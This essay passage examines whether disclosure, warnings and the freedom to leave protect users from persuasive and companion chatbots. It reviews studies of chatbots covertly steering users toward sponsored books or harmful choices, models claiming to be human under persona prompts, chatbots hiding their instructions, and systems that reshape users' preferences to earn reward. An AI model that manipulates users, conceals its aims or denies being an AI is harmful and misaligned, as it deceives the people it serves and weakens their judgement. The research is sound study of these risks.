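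If the gap is real, it supports identity disclosure only where a user would otherwise take the chatbot for a person. An operator could gain influence by passing its chatbot off as human, and a label would remove that gain. The woman with the companion app gets no such benefit, because she already knows she is talking to a chatbot.

Labels also weaken the effect of AI-generated images more than that of AI-written arguments. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments on posts with AI-generated images, in which labels lowered belief in what the image implied by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations, a modest but clear effect. A photograph of a flood is evidence of a flood only if a camera took it, so a reader who learns that software made the image loses a reason to believe the flood happened. An argument for a policy loses much less of its force when the reader learns that a machine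 wrote it.

### Knowing that someone is trying to persuade you

The persuasion knowledge model, proposed by the marketing researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright in 1994, helps to explain why intent matters more than identity. They argued that people learn over their lives how others try to influence them. When someone tries to persuade them, they draw on this knowledge and on what they know about the topic and the persuader. Once they recognise an action as a tactic, its meaning changes. A customer who enjoys a shop assistant's compliment may become wary when she realises that every customer gets one.

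People who recognise a tactic may still choose not to resist it. In the model, people use persuasion knowledge to pursue their own goals, so a customer who wants the coat may enjoy the compliment and still buy the coat. The companion user could likewise recognise her app's "one more thing" as a tactic and still want to hear it.

An AI label adds to what people know about the persuader but does not reveal that anyone is trying to persuade them, so on this theory it gives them no new reason to be on guard. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's results fit this theory. Compared with the label alone, the intent disclosure raised people's awareness of the persuasion attempt by 0.71 points on a seven-point scale. People who saw the intent disclosure also reported arguing back more in their heads and rated the conversation as more manipulative. In their messages, 15.5% of them disagreed explicitly, with phrases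 such as "not convinced", compared with 7.1% of people who had seen no notice. They were hardly angrier. The researchers asked about awareness only after measuring attitudes, so they cannot prove that awareness caused the smaller shift in attitudes, but it is a good candidate.

Warning people that a chatbot favours the opposing political party can have a similar effect. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, for example that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT then tried to talk them out of it. Some participants first read that its training data leaned towards sources favouring the opposing party, and saw a picture of OpenAI's Sam Altman with a politician from that party. The warning reduced the change in belief by 28%. Participants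 who saw it wrote more and argued more, as those who saw the intent disclosure did, rather than withdrawing.

Another group in the same experiment read a general caveat that AI models can be biased and that developers try to correct this, with no mention of which way the bias runs. The partisan warnings reduced persuasion significantly more than this caveat did. People apparently respond to information that sets the chatbot's interests against their own, even when resistance does them no good. In these chats, ChatGPT was defending the view of most economists under instructions to stay truthful, so the warning protected a mistaken belief. Rivals of a sound source could use the same method to make people distrust it.

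### How disclosure can backfire

Disclosure may also change the behaviour of the person who makes it. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore demonstrated this with human advisers in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Participants estimated the value of coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance, with help from advisers who had examined it closely. Some advisers earned more when the participant's estimate was accurate, and others earned more when it was high. The second group inflated their figures, and did so more when they had to disclose how they were paid. Participants allowed for the conflict of interest when it was disclosed, but not by enough, and made worse estimates than when it was not disclosed.

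Cain and colleagues offered two explanations for the advisers' behaviour. Advisers may feel that exaggerating is fair once the listener has been warned. They may also exaggerate more because they expect the listener to discount their advice.

The second of these could occur even if a chatbot feels nothing. Suppose a developer trains a model on conversations in which users have already seen an intent disclosure, and rewards it for changing their minds. Training may then favour whatever persuades people despite the notice. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment could not detect this, because their chatbot behaved the same way whatever people had seen. That was the right design for isolating the effect on users, but it means that the halving of persuasion was measured for a chatbot that does not adapt. Cain and colleagues' evidence concerns people, so extending it to chatbots is conjecture,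 though developers could easily test it.

Some laws require chatbots to keep reminding users that they are not human, on the assumption that people will grow less attached if they keep in mind that the chatbot feels nothing. Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology, criticised these laws in an opinion paper in February 2026. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* sets out their argument. According to the two researchers, several studies have found that people in relationships with chatbots become strongly attached even though they know perfectly well that the chatbot is not human.

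They also argue that a reminder could deepen the attachment. People often confide in a chatbot because it is not human and will not judge them or gossip about them. Confiding tends to create closeness, so reminding users that the chatbot is not human may encourage them to confide in it and become more attached. Frei and Sparzynski (2025), in *Why Simple Bot Transparency Won’t Protect Users From AI Companions*, make a similar point and add that socially anxious users are especially likely to trust a system more when they know it is artificial.

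The other danger is that disclosure could cause distress. Laestadius says a lonely person may feel "even more alone" on hearing that her one source of support isn't human. Campos-Castillo warns that in extreme cases a reminder could contribute to suicidal thoughts, and points to a young person whose final message expressed a wish to join the chatbot.

These claims are not equally well supported. Studies of chatbot users have found that people can know they are talking to a chatbot and still be attached to it. The claim that reminders increase attachment is an inference from how confiding works, and the case of the young person does not show that a reminder caused any harm. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo do not present the matter as settled and, according to Michigan State University (2026), urge researchers to find out how reminders affect emotional dependence and how best to phrase them.

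The timing of reminders is in dispute. Frei and Sparzynski suggest that lawmakers consider confining periodic reminders to emotional or intimate conversations, where users are most likely to forget what they are talking to. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think reminders are most likely to hurt in those same conversations. New York's law requires reminders at fixed intervals, whatever the topic. An experiment that assigned users of companion chatbots to different reminder schedules and followed them for some months could show who is right. Until there is such evidence, the case for frequently reminding adults who already know they are talking to a chatbot is weak, though it is also unproven that these reminders do serious damage.

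Frei and Sparzynski also want the notice to contain more, and point to a North Carolina bill that would require companion chatbots to disclose that they are statistical models, are not sentient and do not feel love. A user can know that her companion is software and still think it misses her, so this disclosure might correct a belief that "you are talking to an AI" does not. She would not learn from it what the company gains when she uses the companion.

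Operators have little reason to disclose their intent voluntarily. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, people who saw the intent disclosure rated the campaign's methods as less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against organisations that use them. The AI label did not have these effects. A business free to choose would pick the AI label over the intent disclosure, and if it had to state a purpose, it would have an incentive to choose a bland one. The researchers therefore want intent disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

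### Asking the chatbot

In *Disclosure by Design*, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) argue that a model should state plainly that it is an AI whenever someone asks directly. This rule leaves role-play uninterrupted until the user asks, and it still works when an operator has left out the on-screen label or when there is no screen, as on a phone call.

They asked six models 20 versions of the question in text, such as "Are you a human?" They repeated each version ten times under each of 35 system prompts, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model before the user's first message. This made 7,000 tests per model. Only a clear statement counted as disclosure, so a model that dodged the question failed.

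When the system prompt described a helpful assistant, most of the models disclosed that they were AIs almost every time. Hume's EVI, a model built mainly for voice, did so much less often. When the prompt gave the model a simple persona, such as a 20-year-old woman called Jane, disclosure fell below 50% for most of them. It fell further when the model was told to stay in character. When explicitly told not to admit to being an AI, every model disclosed in fewer than 1.5% of tests. Even when the researchers kept that instruction but added a line telling the model always to disclose when asked, the rate stayed below 25%.

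The middle result matters most for companions, because a companion app usually gives its model a name and a personality. A developer who writes such a persona without meaning to deceive anyone could end up with a chatbot that claims to be human. Gausen and colleagues tested somewhat older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, with a single question in English and no earlier conversation. Newer models may do better, and a long relationship could raise or lower the rate. Washington's law will forbid chatbots from explicitly claiming to be human, so operators there will have to test their own personas.

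A chatbot that honestly says it is an AI has still not disclosed its purpose. Gausen and colleagues separate questions about what a system is from questions about the role it plays, and would let a companion chatbot answer yes to "Are you my girlfriend?" Their standard does not cover a user who asks whether the app is trying to keep her talking. The answer depends on what the model's training rewarded and on the developer's instructions. The model may have no reliable information about its training, and it may have been instructed not to reveal its instructions. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr instructed their chatbot not to reveal its assigned strategy, and when they scanned all 1,500 conversations, they found only one in which it did.

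## Whether users notice that they are being steered

An intent disclosure works by making people aware that someone is trying to influence them. Most chatbots give no such disclosure, so users have to notice the influence themselves. Users who don't notice it can't treat it as a reason to leave, discount what the chatbot says, or warn others.

Users who don't notice that they are being steered could still leave out of dissatisfaction if the steering made conversations unpleasant or left them with things they disliked. Experiments on shopping and advice suggest that this protection is weak, because people mostly like the chatbots that steer them.

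### Choosing a book

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American e-book readers to pick a book that they expected to receive after the study. The catalogue held 5,495 real Kindle titles, priced at $7.40 on average. For each search, the software randomly marked a fifth of the results internally as sponsored. Sponsored books were therefore no better or worse than the rest, and someone choosing at random would pick one about 20% of the time.

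Some participants used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books at the top without labelling them. Others used a chatbot that showed five books at a time, again with the sponsored one first, and gave only the catalogue's descriptions. The rest used one of three versions of a chatbot instructed to talk them into the sponsored books. The plain version pushed hard and never mentioned sponsorship. The labelled version came with a warning that the chatbot would promote some books, and a "Sponsored" label beside each one. The covert version was instructed to persuade without arousing suspicion. Each chatbot ran on one of five models: Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek v3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 or Qwen3 235b.

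| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias | Detection score | Kept the book over $1, before and after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% | 33.1%, then 31.8% |
| Neutral chatbot | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% | 30.3%, then 27.0% |
| Persuasive chatbot | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% | 37.6%, then 32.4% |
| Persuasive chatbot with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% | 38.8%, then 33.8% |
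| Covert persuasive chatbot | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% | 38.2%, then 33.0% |

Replacing the search page with a neutral chatbot did not significantly change what people chose. Instructing the chatbot to persuade them raised the share of sponsored choices to 61.2%. The five models were about equally persuasive, so the result does not depend on one company's product.

The labels and the warning lowered that share by 5.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The plausible range runs from a drop of about 15 points to a rise of about 4, so the labels may have helped more than the average suggests. The comparison is also less reliable because the researchers tested the plain version in January 2026 and the labelled one in February, with different participants. But even a 15-point drop would leave 46% of people choosing a sponsored book, more than twice the rate expected by chance.

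This effect is weaker than the one Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found, where disclosing a campaign chatbot's intent halved its influence. People may have more reason to resist a campaign that wants to change their opinions than a shop that wants to sell them a novel they might enjoy anyway. Another explanation, suggested by Salvi and colleagues, is that participants saw that a book was sponsored but did not connect this with the way the chatbot was arguing.

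The chatbots steered people partly through how they described the books that weren't sponsored. Sponsored books nearly always got superlatives or emotional language, and in the plain version their descriptions were 67 words longer on average. But people were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot attached caveats to the alternatives or described them flatly. Linking a book to the reader's stated tastes also predicted a sponsored choice, though less strongly. The models chose these tactics themselves, so the tactics may not have caused the choices.

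If they did, that helps explain why people find this kind of steering hard to see. A reader can recognise gushing praise, but she cannot tell that a dull description has left out what she would have liked about a book. Checking facts would not help her much either, because the models' claims seldom contradicted the catalogue.

### How many people noticed

After choosing, participants said whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes then ticked the books they thought the system had favoured, from a list of everything it had shown them. Their detection score was the share of ticked books that were sponsored, and everyone who said no scored zero. The average score was 17.9% with the plain persuasive chatbot, 35.1% with labels and a warning, and 9.5% with the covert version.

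These averages combine how many people suspected anything with how well they identified the favoured books. With the plain persuasive chatbot, only 22.3% of people reported any bias, but on average 80% of the books those people ticked were sponsored, so the main difficulty was becoming suspicious in the first place.

On the search page, where no chatbot was trying to persuade them, 11.7% of people still reported bias, and the books they ticked were sponsored only slightly more often than chance. With the covert chatbot, 14.6% reported bias, which was not significantly higher. But 68% of the books they ticked were sponsored, so some of them had noticed real bias.

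About 60% of the people who saw the labelled version said they had noticed no bias, even though the labels were on the screen and the researchers had warned them about the promotion. The wording of the question may explain part of this, because someone who saw a "Sponsored" label and took it for ordinary advertising could truthfully say she had noticed no bias. The share who reported bias therefore probably understates how many people knew about the promotion. It better indicates how many thought the promotion had affected the advice, which people have to realise before they can discount it.

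Telling the chatbot to hide its intent made it less persuasive as well as harder to detect. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the plain version increased sponsored choices by about 34 percentage points and the covert version by about 14. Detection scores rose over the same baseline by about 14 points for the plain version and 6 for the covert one. The instruction to hide intent therefore reduced both increases by roughly 60%.

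A company that wanted a single sale would do best with open pressure, but one that depends on customers coming back every day might prefer covert persuasion, because customers who notice can leave and small effects could add up over many conversations. Salvi and colleagues studied only one session per person, so they could not see whether the effects accumulate or whether regular users come to notice the persuasion.

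The steering did not make users less satisfied, so dissatisfaction did not alert them to it. On a five-point scale, people rated their experience with the plain persuasive chatbot 4.16, the same as with the neutral chatbot and higher than the 3.85 for the search page. They were also about as confident as the other groups that their book suited them.

### Advice with a hidden aim

People also ask chatbots for advice about their feelings and relationships, where they may be less alert to a commercial motive. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested both kinds of advice with 233 people and GPT-4o. Participants considered made-up situations, such as buying a fitness tracker on a budget or falling out with a close friend. Each situation had one good option and three designed to be harmful. Participants rated the options, discussed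 them with the chatbot for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

The neutral version of the chatbot was meant to help. A second version had a hidden objective and received 100 points if the person came to favour a particular harmful option. A third had the same objective and a list of psychological tactics for achieving it. In the emotional situations, people switched to a harmful option in about 42% of cases with either manipulative version, compared with 13% with the neutral one. For purchases, the rate was about 60% with the manipulative versions. The paper gives the neutral version's rate for purchases as 28% in the results and 36% in the abstract, but the gap is large either way.

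Between 76% and 87% of the people who used a manipulative version of the chatbot called it helpful. Sabour and colleagues did not ask whether participants suspected a hidden motive, but some said so unprompted. In the purchase situations, 13% did so when the chatbot had only a hidden objective and 29% when it also had the list of tactics. The tactics did not lead to more harmful choices, but they seem to have made the manipulation easier to notice. In the emotional situations, only 8% and 10% mentioned a hidden motive, not significantly more than the 2.5% with the neutral chatbot.

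With about 40 people in each group, these percentages rest on a handful of comments, and other participants may have had suspicions they didn't mention. The pattern is still plausible, because shoppers know that sellers want their money, but people who confide in someone about a friendship don't usually ask who profits from the reply. Conversations with companion apps are mostly of this second kind. The experiment used hypothetical choices and excluded people with mental or physical illnesses, so the rates could be quite different among real companion users.

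Outside a laboratory, the risk that users will notice may restrain operators from steering them. The field experiment *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) attributes the gap between results like its own and those of survey experiments partly to how conversations start. Few users raise a given political topic, and if a chatbot brings it up unprompted, as Grok did in one episode, people may notice and use the chatbot less. Survey experiments avoid this problem by assigning the topic.

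That is a good reason to expect less political steering in practice than the survey experiments suggest. But it protects users less when they raise the subject themselves. A shopper who asks for a novel has invited a recommendation, and someone who says goodbye to a companion app has given it a natural opening to discuss whether she should leave.

### Telling people afterwards

Noticing that they are being steered helps protect users only if it would change what they do. Salvi and colleagues tested this by asking participants to choose between keeping their book and taking a dollar. They then explained the whole experiment, including which books were sponsored, and offered the choice again.

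After the explanation, the share of people keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion conditions. It fell by 3.2 points with the neutral chatbot and by 1.2 points with the search page, though the search page result could be due to chance. Of the roughly 150 people who had first kept their book with the plain persuasive chatbot, 26 switched to the dollar, while five people switched from the dollar to the book.

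For those 26, the steering was apparently a reason to decide differently, but they didn't know about it when they decided. Most people who had kept their book still kept it, though this alone doesn't show that the chatbot had left their judgement intact. The percentages also include people who had chosen an unsponsored book, so the change may have been larger among those who had chosen a sponsored one.

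The fall was just as large in the group that had seen the labels and the warning. Salvi and colleagues think participants learned more from the final explanation, which described the study as being about AI manipulation, than from the labels. If so, participants who saw the labels had known that the chatbot was promoting some books but had not understood how it was affecting them.

Participants had little at stake. Over 60% preferred a dollar to their book even before the explanation, and in a pilot nearly everyone took the money when offered two dollars. People might watch more carefully for steering when choosing a pension or a medicine, though they might also have more to regret. The researchers could not supply the e-books and paid out their price instead, but they learned this only after collecting the data, so it did not affect anyone's choice.

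### Flags during the conversation

If people seldom notice steering unaided, software could point it out as it happens. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) introduced an interface that does this and tested it with 488 Americans. Each participant asked a chatbot running on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite for advice on one of eight topics. The chatbot was secretly steering them towards a harmful belief. For example, it might encourage someone who asked about managing money to take big risks.

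Of these participants, 250 had a plain chat window and 238 had DISARM. After the chatbot's third reply, DISARM interrupted with a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. It also tagged every reply that used a manipulative tactic as emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Clicking on the reply highlighted the manipulative phrase, explained how the tactic might be working on the reader, and identified the hidden incentive behind it. A summary in the corner kept count for the whole conversation.

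Participants rated a statement of the harmful belief from 0 to 100 before and after the chat. Their ratings moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's goal in the plain window and 3.3 points with DISARM, a reduction of 78%. The flags also made people more doubtful that the chatbot had good intentions. On a seven-point scale, the DISARM group's average rating was 3.5 and the other group's was 5.0, so people without the flags tended to trust a chatbot that was manipulating them.

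This is the strongest protection in any of these experiments, but there are reasons to be cautious about the figure. Smith and colleagues tested the notice, the tags, the explanations and the summary together, so they cannot tell which of these was responsible for the effect. Some participants may also have been reluctant to report a change of mind after reading that the chatbot was manipulating them. Finally, every chatbot in the experiment was manipulative, so a person who rejected everything the chatbot said would have done as well as one who judged each claim on its merits.

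The researchers instructed the chatbot to plan each reply before writing it, choosing at most one tactic and one hidden incentive. DISARM's interface displayed what the plan contained, so it did not have to work out the hidden incentives from the conversation. The researchers call this an oracle design. It let them test whether accurate flags help people, separately from whether software can produce them.

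The researchers had tried to label the chatbot's replies from the text alone, but even trained readers could not reliably tell what it had planned. When two of the researchers labelled the same 100 replies, their agreement was only moderate, at 0.35 to 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model given the same task barely agreed with them, scoring 0.01 to 0.11.

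An independent browser extension would have only the text to analyze, so it could not do what DISARM did until someone builds a much better detector. An unreliable detector could lead users to trust a manipulative reply because it had no tag, or to reject sound advice they needed because it was flagged.

The company that runs a chatbot is better placed than users to detect steering, because it can read its own instructions and the model's plans, but it has the least interest in disclosing them. A law could require the company to show users hidden incentives and let auditors check these disclosures against the instructions. That would expose a shop that tells its chatbot to push certain books. It would be less effective against a companion chatbot that learned to plead with users through training rather than from an instruction.

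### When a warning becomes a reason to stay

Smith and colleagues worry that an interface like theirs could become a "protective honeypot". Flagging manipulation while the conversation continues may suggest to users that it is safe to keep talking. If the interface tagged the companion app's plea to stay as emotional pressure, the woman using the app might feel able to handle it and talk for another hour. She would then be worse off than if she had closed the app, even though she had noticed the influence.

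The experiment could not test this, because everyone had to send at least seven messages. Smith and colleagues did find that the flags lowered ratings of how ethical the chatbot was by 0.85 standard deviations, but lowered the intention to act on its advice by only 0.52, so people can evidently distrust a chatbot and still intend to follow some of its advice.

The researchers also sorted the 1,927 messages that the DISARM group wrote. About 41% offered no resistance, 28% disputed what the chatbot had said, and under 5% challenged its motives. These figures understate resistance after the warning because they cover whole conversations of about eight messages, the first three of which came before the warning. People who resisted less moved further towards the chatbot's goal, but they may have been easier to persuade from the start.

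Smith and colleagues therefore want such tools to offer ways out as well as explanations. Depending on how serious and persistent the manipulation is, the interface could suggest a fresh conversation, another chatbot, a non-AI source, or stopping altogether. They also want future studies to let participants leave at any time and to record when and why they do. The 78% smaller change in belief shows that flags can protect people who stay, but without that evidence it is unclear whether flags help anyone leave.

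### Believing that it happens to other people

A warning can also fail because the reader thinks it applies to somebody else. Psychologists call people's belief that they are less easily influenced than others the "illusion of invulnerability". Sagarin, Cialdini and colleagues (2002), in *Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability*, studied it in three experiments that taught people to resist deceptive advertisements.

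The training dealt with appeals to authority. An advertisement for a medicine might feature a doctor who knows the field or an actor who plays one on television, and only the doctor's opinion is a reason to buy. After the training, advertisements that used authority illegitimately persuaded people less, and those that used it legitimately persuaded them more. In the second experiment, the resistance carried over to new examples, lasted over time and appeared outside the laboratory. In the third, resistance was greatest when the researchers also dispelled participants' belief in their own invulnerability. For this, participants had to see their own vulnerability, not just hear about people in general.

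These results show that trained participants became more discriminating, whereas the DISARM chatbot experiment could not separate good judgement from blanket distrust. Sagarin and colleagues also suggest why standard notices do so little. A user who reads that a chatbot may try to persuade its users can still think that it will persuade only the others. A companion app could instead show a user her own record, for example that she typed a goodbye on twenty evenings last month and was still talking half an hour later on fourteen of them. The numbers are invented, and it is a guess that a lesson learned from advertisements would carry over to a companion, but an operator could easily produce such a record.

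Training of this kind depends on having something to recognise. An advertisement stays the same while people examine it, and they can spot a fake expert once they know to look. A user could also learn to spot a tactic like "Please don't leave". She would find it much harder to spot a companion using the booksellers' method, speaking warmly about the evening's conversation and flatly about the friends she was on her way to meet.

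## How influence can alter the judgement that leaving depends on

The woman with the companion app may notice that it encourages her to keep talking, but months of use may have changed how much she values another hour of conversation relative to an hour with friends or an hour of sleep.

The argument that this weakens the safeguard has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The freedom to leave protects a user from a harmful service only if she can judge that staying is worse for her than leaving.
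2. Some influence changes that judgement in favour of staying.
3. The freedom to leave therefore protects her less against that influence than against other faults in the service, and the stronger the influence is, the less it protects her.

Like a slow or boring chatbot, one that wrongly convinces people they need it gives them a reason to leave, but it also makes that reason harder to see.

The first premise has exceptions. People sometimes get away from a harmful service by luck, because a phone breaks or a sister intervenes, and a company may improve its product after other customers leave. These events help the user, but they don't show that an informed adult can protect herself. The second premise is hard to deny in general, although only experiments can show how strongly chatbots have this effect. The conclusion is a matter of degree, since an influence that makes staying seem slightly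 more valuable leaves most of the protection in place.

### An older dispute about leaving communities

Political theorists have had much the same argument about religious and cultural groups. Churches, ethnic groups and families restrict their members in ways that would be unjust if a state did so, and members who complain may be told to "love it or leave it", in the words of *Rights of Exit* (2009).

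Fagan (2006), in *Challenging the Right of Exit ‘Remedy’*, criticises Chandran Kukathas's case for relying on the right to leave, the most ambitious defence of that position. Kukathas holds that the right to leave a community is a person's only fundamental right, and that the state should stay out of a community's internal affairs as long as people have that right. Fagan objects that the right helps a member only if life in the group has not damaged her ability to judge how much it harms her and to act on that judgement.

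Groups can keep members by forbidding an alternative or punishing those who choose it. Fagan thinks defenders of exit recognise these obstacles but overlook a deeper one, which arises when leaving would mean becoming a different person. Fagan's main example comes from Sawitri Saharso's research on abused wives in Hindu communities in the Netherlands. These women could legally divorce, but according to Saharso they had generally grown up believing that a wife must obey her husband unconditionally and that a woman matures through marriage.

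The example is better evidence of punishment than of altered judgement, because a wife who left also faced banishment and disgraced her family. One woman Fagan quotes calls the honour she had to uphold "false", so she could evidently see what was wrong. But a woman whose judgement had changed completely would not have complained, so researchers would have had no complaint to record. Research on chatbots has the same problem, because users whose judgement has shifted will tend to say they are content.

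Kukathas answers that freedom depends on whether people may act on their preferences, however they came by them. This spares the state from deciding which believers really mean what they believe, a power that majorities have often used against minorities. A company has a much weaker claim to be left alone than a minority does, since a rule about how its chatbot responds when users say goodbye suppresses nobody's way of life. But an adult who downloads an app had a life before it, so the app is unlikely to shape her as thoroughly as the culture she grew up in did.

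People also need somewhere to go when they leave, so *Exit Rights and Entrance Paths* proposes supplementing exit rights with "entrance paths" into general society. Similarly, the value of leaving an AI companion depends on whether the user has friends to see or anything else she would like to do.

### A model of staying and leaving

Let u be what staying is actually worth to a user, and let o be what her best alternative is worth. Let b be the induced bias, the amount by which the system's influence raises her estimate of u. She leaves when u + b is less than o.

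She would be better off leaving whenever u is below o, but she stays unless u is below o − b. The safeguard therefore fails users for whom u lies between o − b and o. In the campaign experiment described earlier, disclosing the chatbot's intent roughly halved its persuasive effect, so the table shows the effect of halving b. All the numbers in the table are invented, and the alternative is worth 50 throughout.

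| True value of staying (u) | Induced bias (b) | What staying seems worth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 15 | 55 | Stays, and is 10 worse off |
| 40 | 7.5 | 47.5 | Leaves |
| 45 | 15 | 60 | Stays, and is 5 worse off |
| 45 | 7.5 | 52.5 | Stays, and is 5 worse off |
| 30 | 15 | 45 | Leaves |

The last row shows that the freedom to leave still gives some protection when judgement is biased. Anyone who would lose more than b by staying still leaves, so a small bias can do only limited harm at each decision. A system that could raise b without limit would remove this protection.

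Halving the bias also reduces the total loss by more than it reduces the number of users who wrongly stay. If u is spread evenly from 0 to 100, the share of users who wrongly stay falls from 15% to 7.5% and their average loss falls from 7.5 points to 3.75, so the total loss falls by three quarters. That is a strong reason to have a disclosure that works. But users who still wrongly stay may face the same decision every day, and a loss of 5 points an evening adds up to 1,000 points after 200 evenings.

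A system can produce the same result by making the alternative look worse. Suppose the companion raises the woman's estimate of staying from 40 to 48, and its flat remarks about her friends lower her estimate of an evening with them from 50 to 43. She stays, just as she would if it had shifted only one of the estimates by 15 points. A warning can overcorrect. If it makes her undervalue the app by 5 points, she will leave an app worth 53 to her for an alternative worth 50.

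The model also suggests a limit to Hirschman's idea that customers discipline a firm by leaving. In the model, the users with the largest bias are the least likely to leave, so a company that counts departures learns less about the people it influences most than about its other users.

### Beliefs, trust in the system and trust in oneself

A chatbot can change what a user believes about a topic, how much she trusts the chatbot, or how much she trusts herself and other people. Most persuasion experiments measure beliefs about a topic. Someone who comes to favour a tax policy after a chat may be mistaken, but she can still judge the chatbot as well as before, and an article or a colleague may correct her. A belief about the alternatives to the chatbot, such as the false belief that her friends found her tiresome last weekend, is more dangerous because it directly affects her decision about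 whether to leave.

The more she trusts the companion, the more weight she gives to what it tells her afterwards. Suppose that without its influence she would value staying at 40, while its messages imply that staying is worth 80. If she gives the companion's figure a weight of 20% and her own 80%, her estimate is 48, and she leaves for an alternative worth 50. If she gives the companion's figure 30%, her estimate is 52, and she stays. These numbers are invented too, but they show that a small rise in trust can reverse her decision even if the companion makes no new claim.

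Doubt about her own judgement has the same effect, because when she trusts herself less, she relies more on other sources. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists as a manipulative tactic making a person doubt her own judgement so that she will rely on the manipulator's advice, which is commonly called gaslighting. A person who has come to think that she always misreads people will hesitate to act on her feeling that the app is bad for her.

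Losing trust in other people removes an independent check. Suppose the woman is judging what the app is worth to her, and gives half the weight to her own estimate of 40, a quarter to the companion's estimate of 80, and a quarter to a friend's estimate of 30. Her combined estimate is 47.5, so she leaves. If she stops listening to the friend but still trusts herself twice as much as the companion, her combined estimate rises to 53.3, so she stays.

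Changes in trust are also harder to reverse than a mistaken belief about a topic, because they affect how she responds to any correction. If she distrusts a friend, she gives the friend's warning less weight, and if she trusts the companion, she may ask it whether a news report about its maker is fair. These changes can be reversed, though. The DISARM flags that Smith and colleagues tested lowered trust in the chatbot as well as belief in its claims, although participants had only just met that chatbot.

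Increased trust in a system is a problem only when users trust it more than its reliability warrants. A user who learns that a chatbot is usually right about train times should rely on it for train times. Experiments on flattery and dependence can test whether chatbots lead users to trust them too much.

### Manipulation of a user who knows about it

Some rules on companion chatbots forbid manipulation, so it matters whether an influence can still be manipulative once the user knows about it. That depends on how one defines manipulation.

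In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define online manipulation as using information technology to influence people's decisions covertly by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. They accept that open temptation is therefore not manipulation. Friends who parade martinis in front of a man who ought not to drink are not manipulating him, because he knows what they are doing and can weigh it like any other consideration. They would be manipulating him if they secretly arranged for him to see articles about the calories in alcohol, even though he might be better off.

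On this account, a user is no longer manipulated once she knows about the influence, but an AI label does not reveal it. Partial knowledge is harder to classify. In interviews that Smith and colleagues held while designing DISARM, one participant described feeling that the chatbot was "trying to push me, but I didn't know how". The political theorist Alan Ware would still count that as manipulation, because he requires only that the target lack knowledge or understanding of how the influence works.

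The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises an objection to the view that manipulation must be hidden. People ordinarily call guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure manipulative, even though they are hard to miss. "Please don't leave" is equally open. Some philosophers reply that only the manipulator's intention must be hidden, but a teenager who nags for a phone hides neither the intention nor the influence.

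Robert Noggle's 1996 account treats manipulation as a kind of trickery, in which the manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. A belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and attention should go to what matters most for the choice. A companion's plea is manipulative in this sense if it is meant to make the woman feel guilty about something that isn't wrong. Telling her this helps only if the guilt goes away. She may know why the developers wanted a sad farewell and still feel that she is abandoning someone.

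Noggle's account is awkward to apply to AI because it requires the manipulator to regard the induced state as faulty. If training on session length produced the plea, perhaps nobody at the company ever thought about guilt. Other philosophers require only that the state be faulty in fact. Michael Klenk, who argues in *Interpersonal Manipulation* that the trickery account fails, treats manipulation as a form of negligence. On his view, a manipulator uses a method of influence without caring whether it shows the target any reason to do what the manipulator wants. A developer fits this description if they keep whatever replies lengthen conversations and never check whether those replies give users a good reason to stay.

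A third group of philosophers defines at least some manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King give the example of a patient who takes a drug to avoid upsetting the doctor. The patient isn't convinced that the drug is best, but finds it awkward to refuse. Knowing about this kind of influence offers little protection, since the patient already fully understands it.

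Pressure also shows that the self-undermining argument does not cover every kind of manipulation. A woman who thinks she should log off but can't face disappointing the companion has judged correctly and failed to act. Noggle's more recent *Mistake Account* (2025), which builds on this kind of case, treats manipulation as getting people to make a mistake, either by adopting a faulty mental state or by acting against their own better judgement. Better information could help with a faulty mental state, but someone who already knows better would be helped more if the companion stopped pleading.

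### Systems that can change what users want

The exit model treats u as fixed, but a system can change what a person wants as well as what she believes. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) examine how this affects training. Developers usually train a system to maximise a reward, a score for how well its behaviour satisfies people, and they assume that the preferences behind the score stay the same. In the paper's model, a person's beliefs, preferences and emotions can change over time, partly because of the system's own actions. The same action can then earn different scores from the same person at different times.

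In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories that would make him a believer. Bob now wants it never to show him such content, even if he becomes a believer, but as a believer he would want it always to show him such content. He scores the first exposure −100, because he still hates it, and each later one +100. The total is 0 after two steps and +100 after three. A system that plans three or more steps ahead and adds up the scores Bob gives at each step will therefore convert him.

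Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on long-run engagement implicitly add up scores in this way, though the comparison is somewhat simplified. The self-undermining argument applies here to training. Users' reactions are supposed to correct the system, but the system can earn a higher score by changing those reactions. Once Bob has become a believer, for example, his reactions no longer correct the system, and he doesn't want to leave it.

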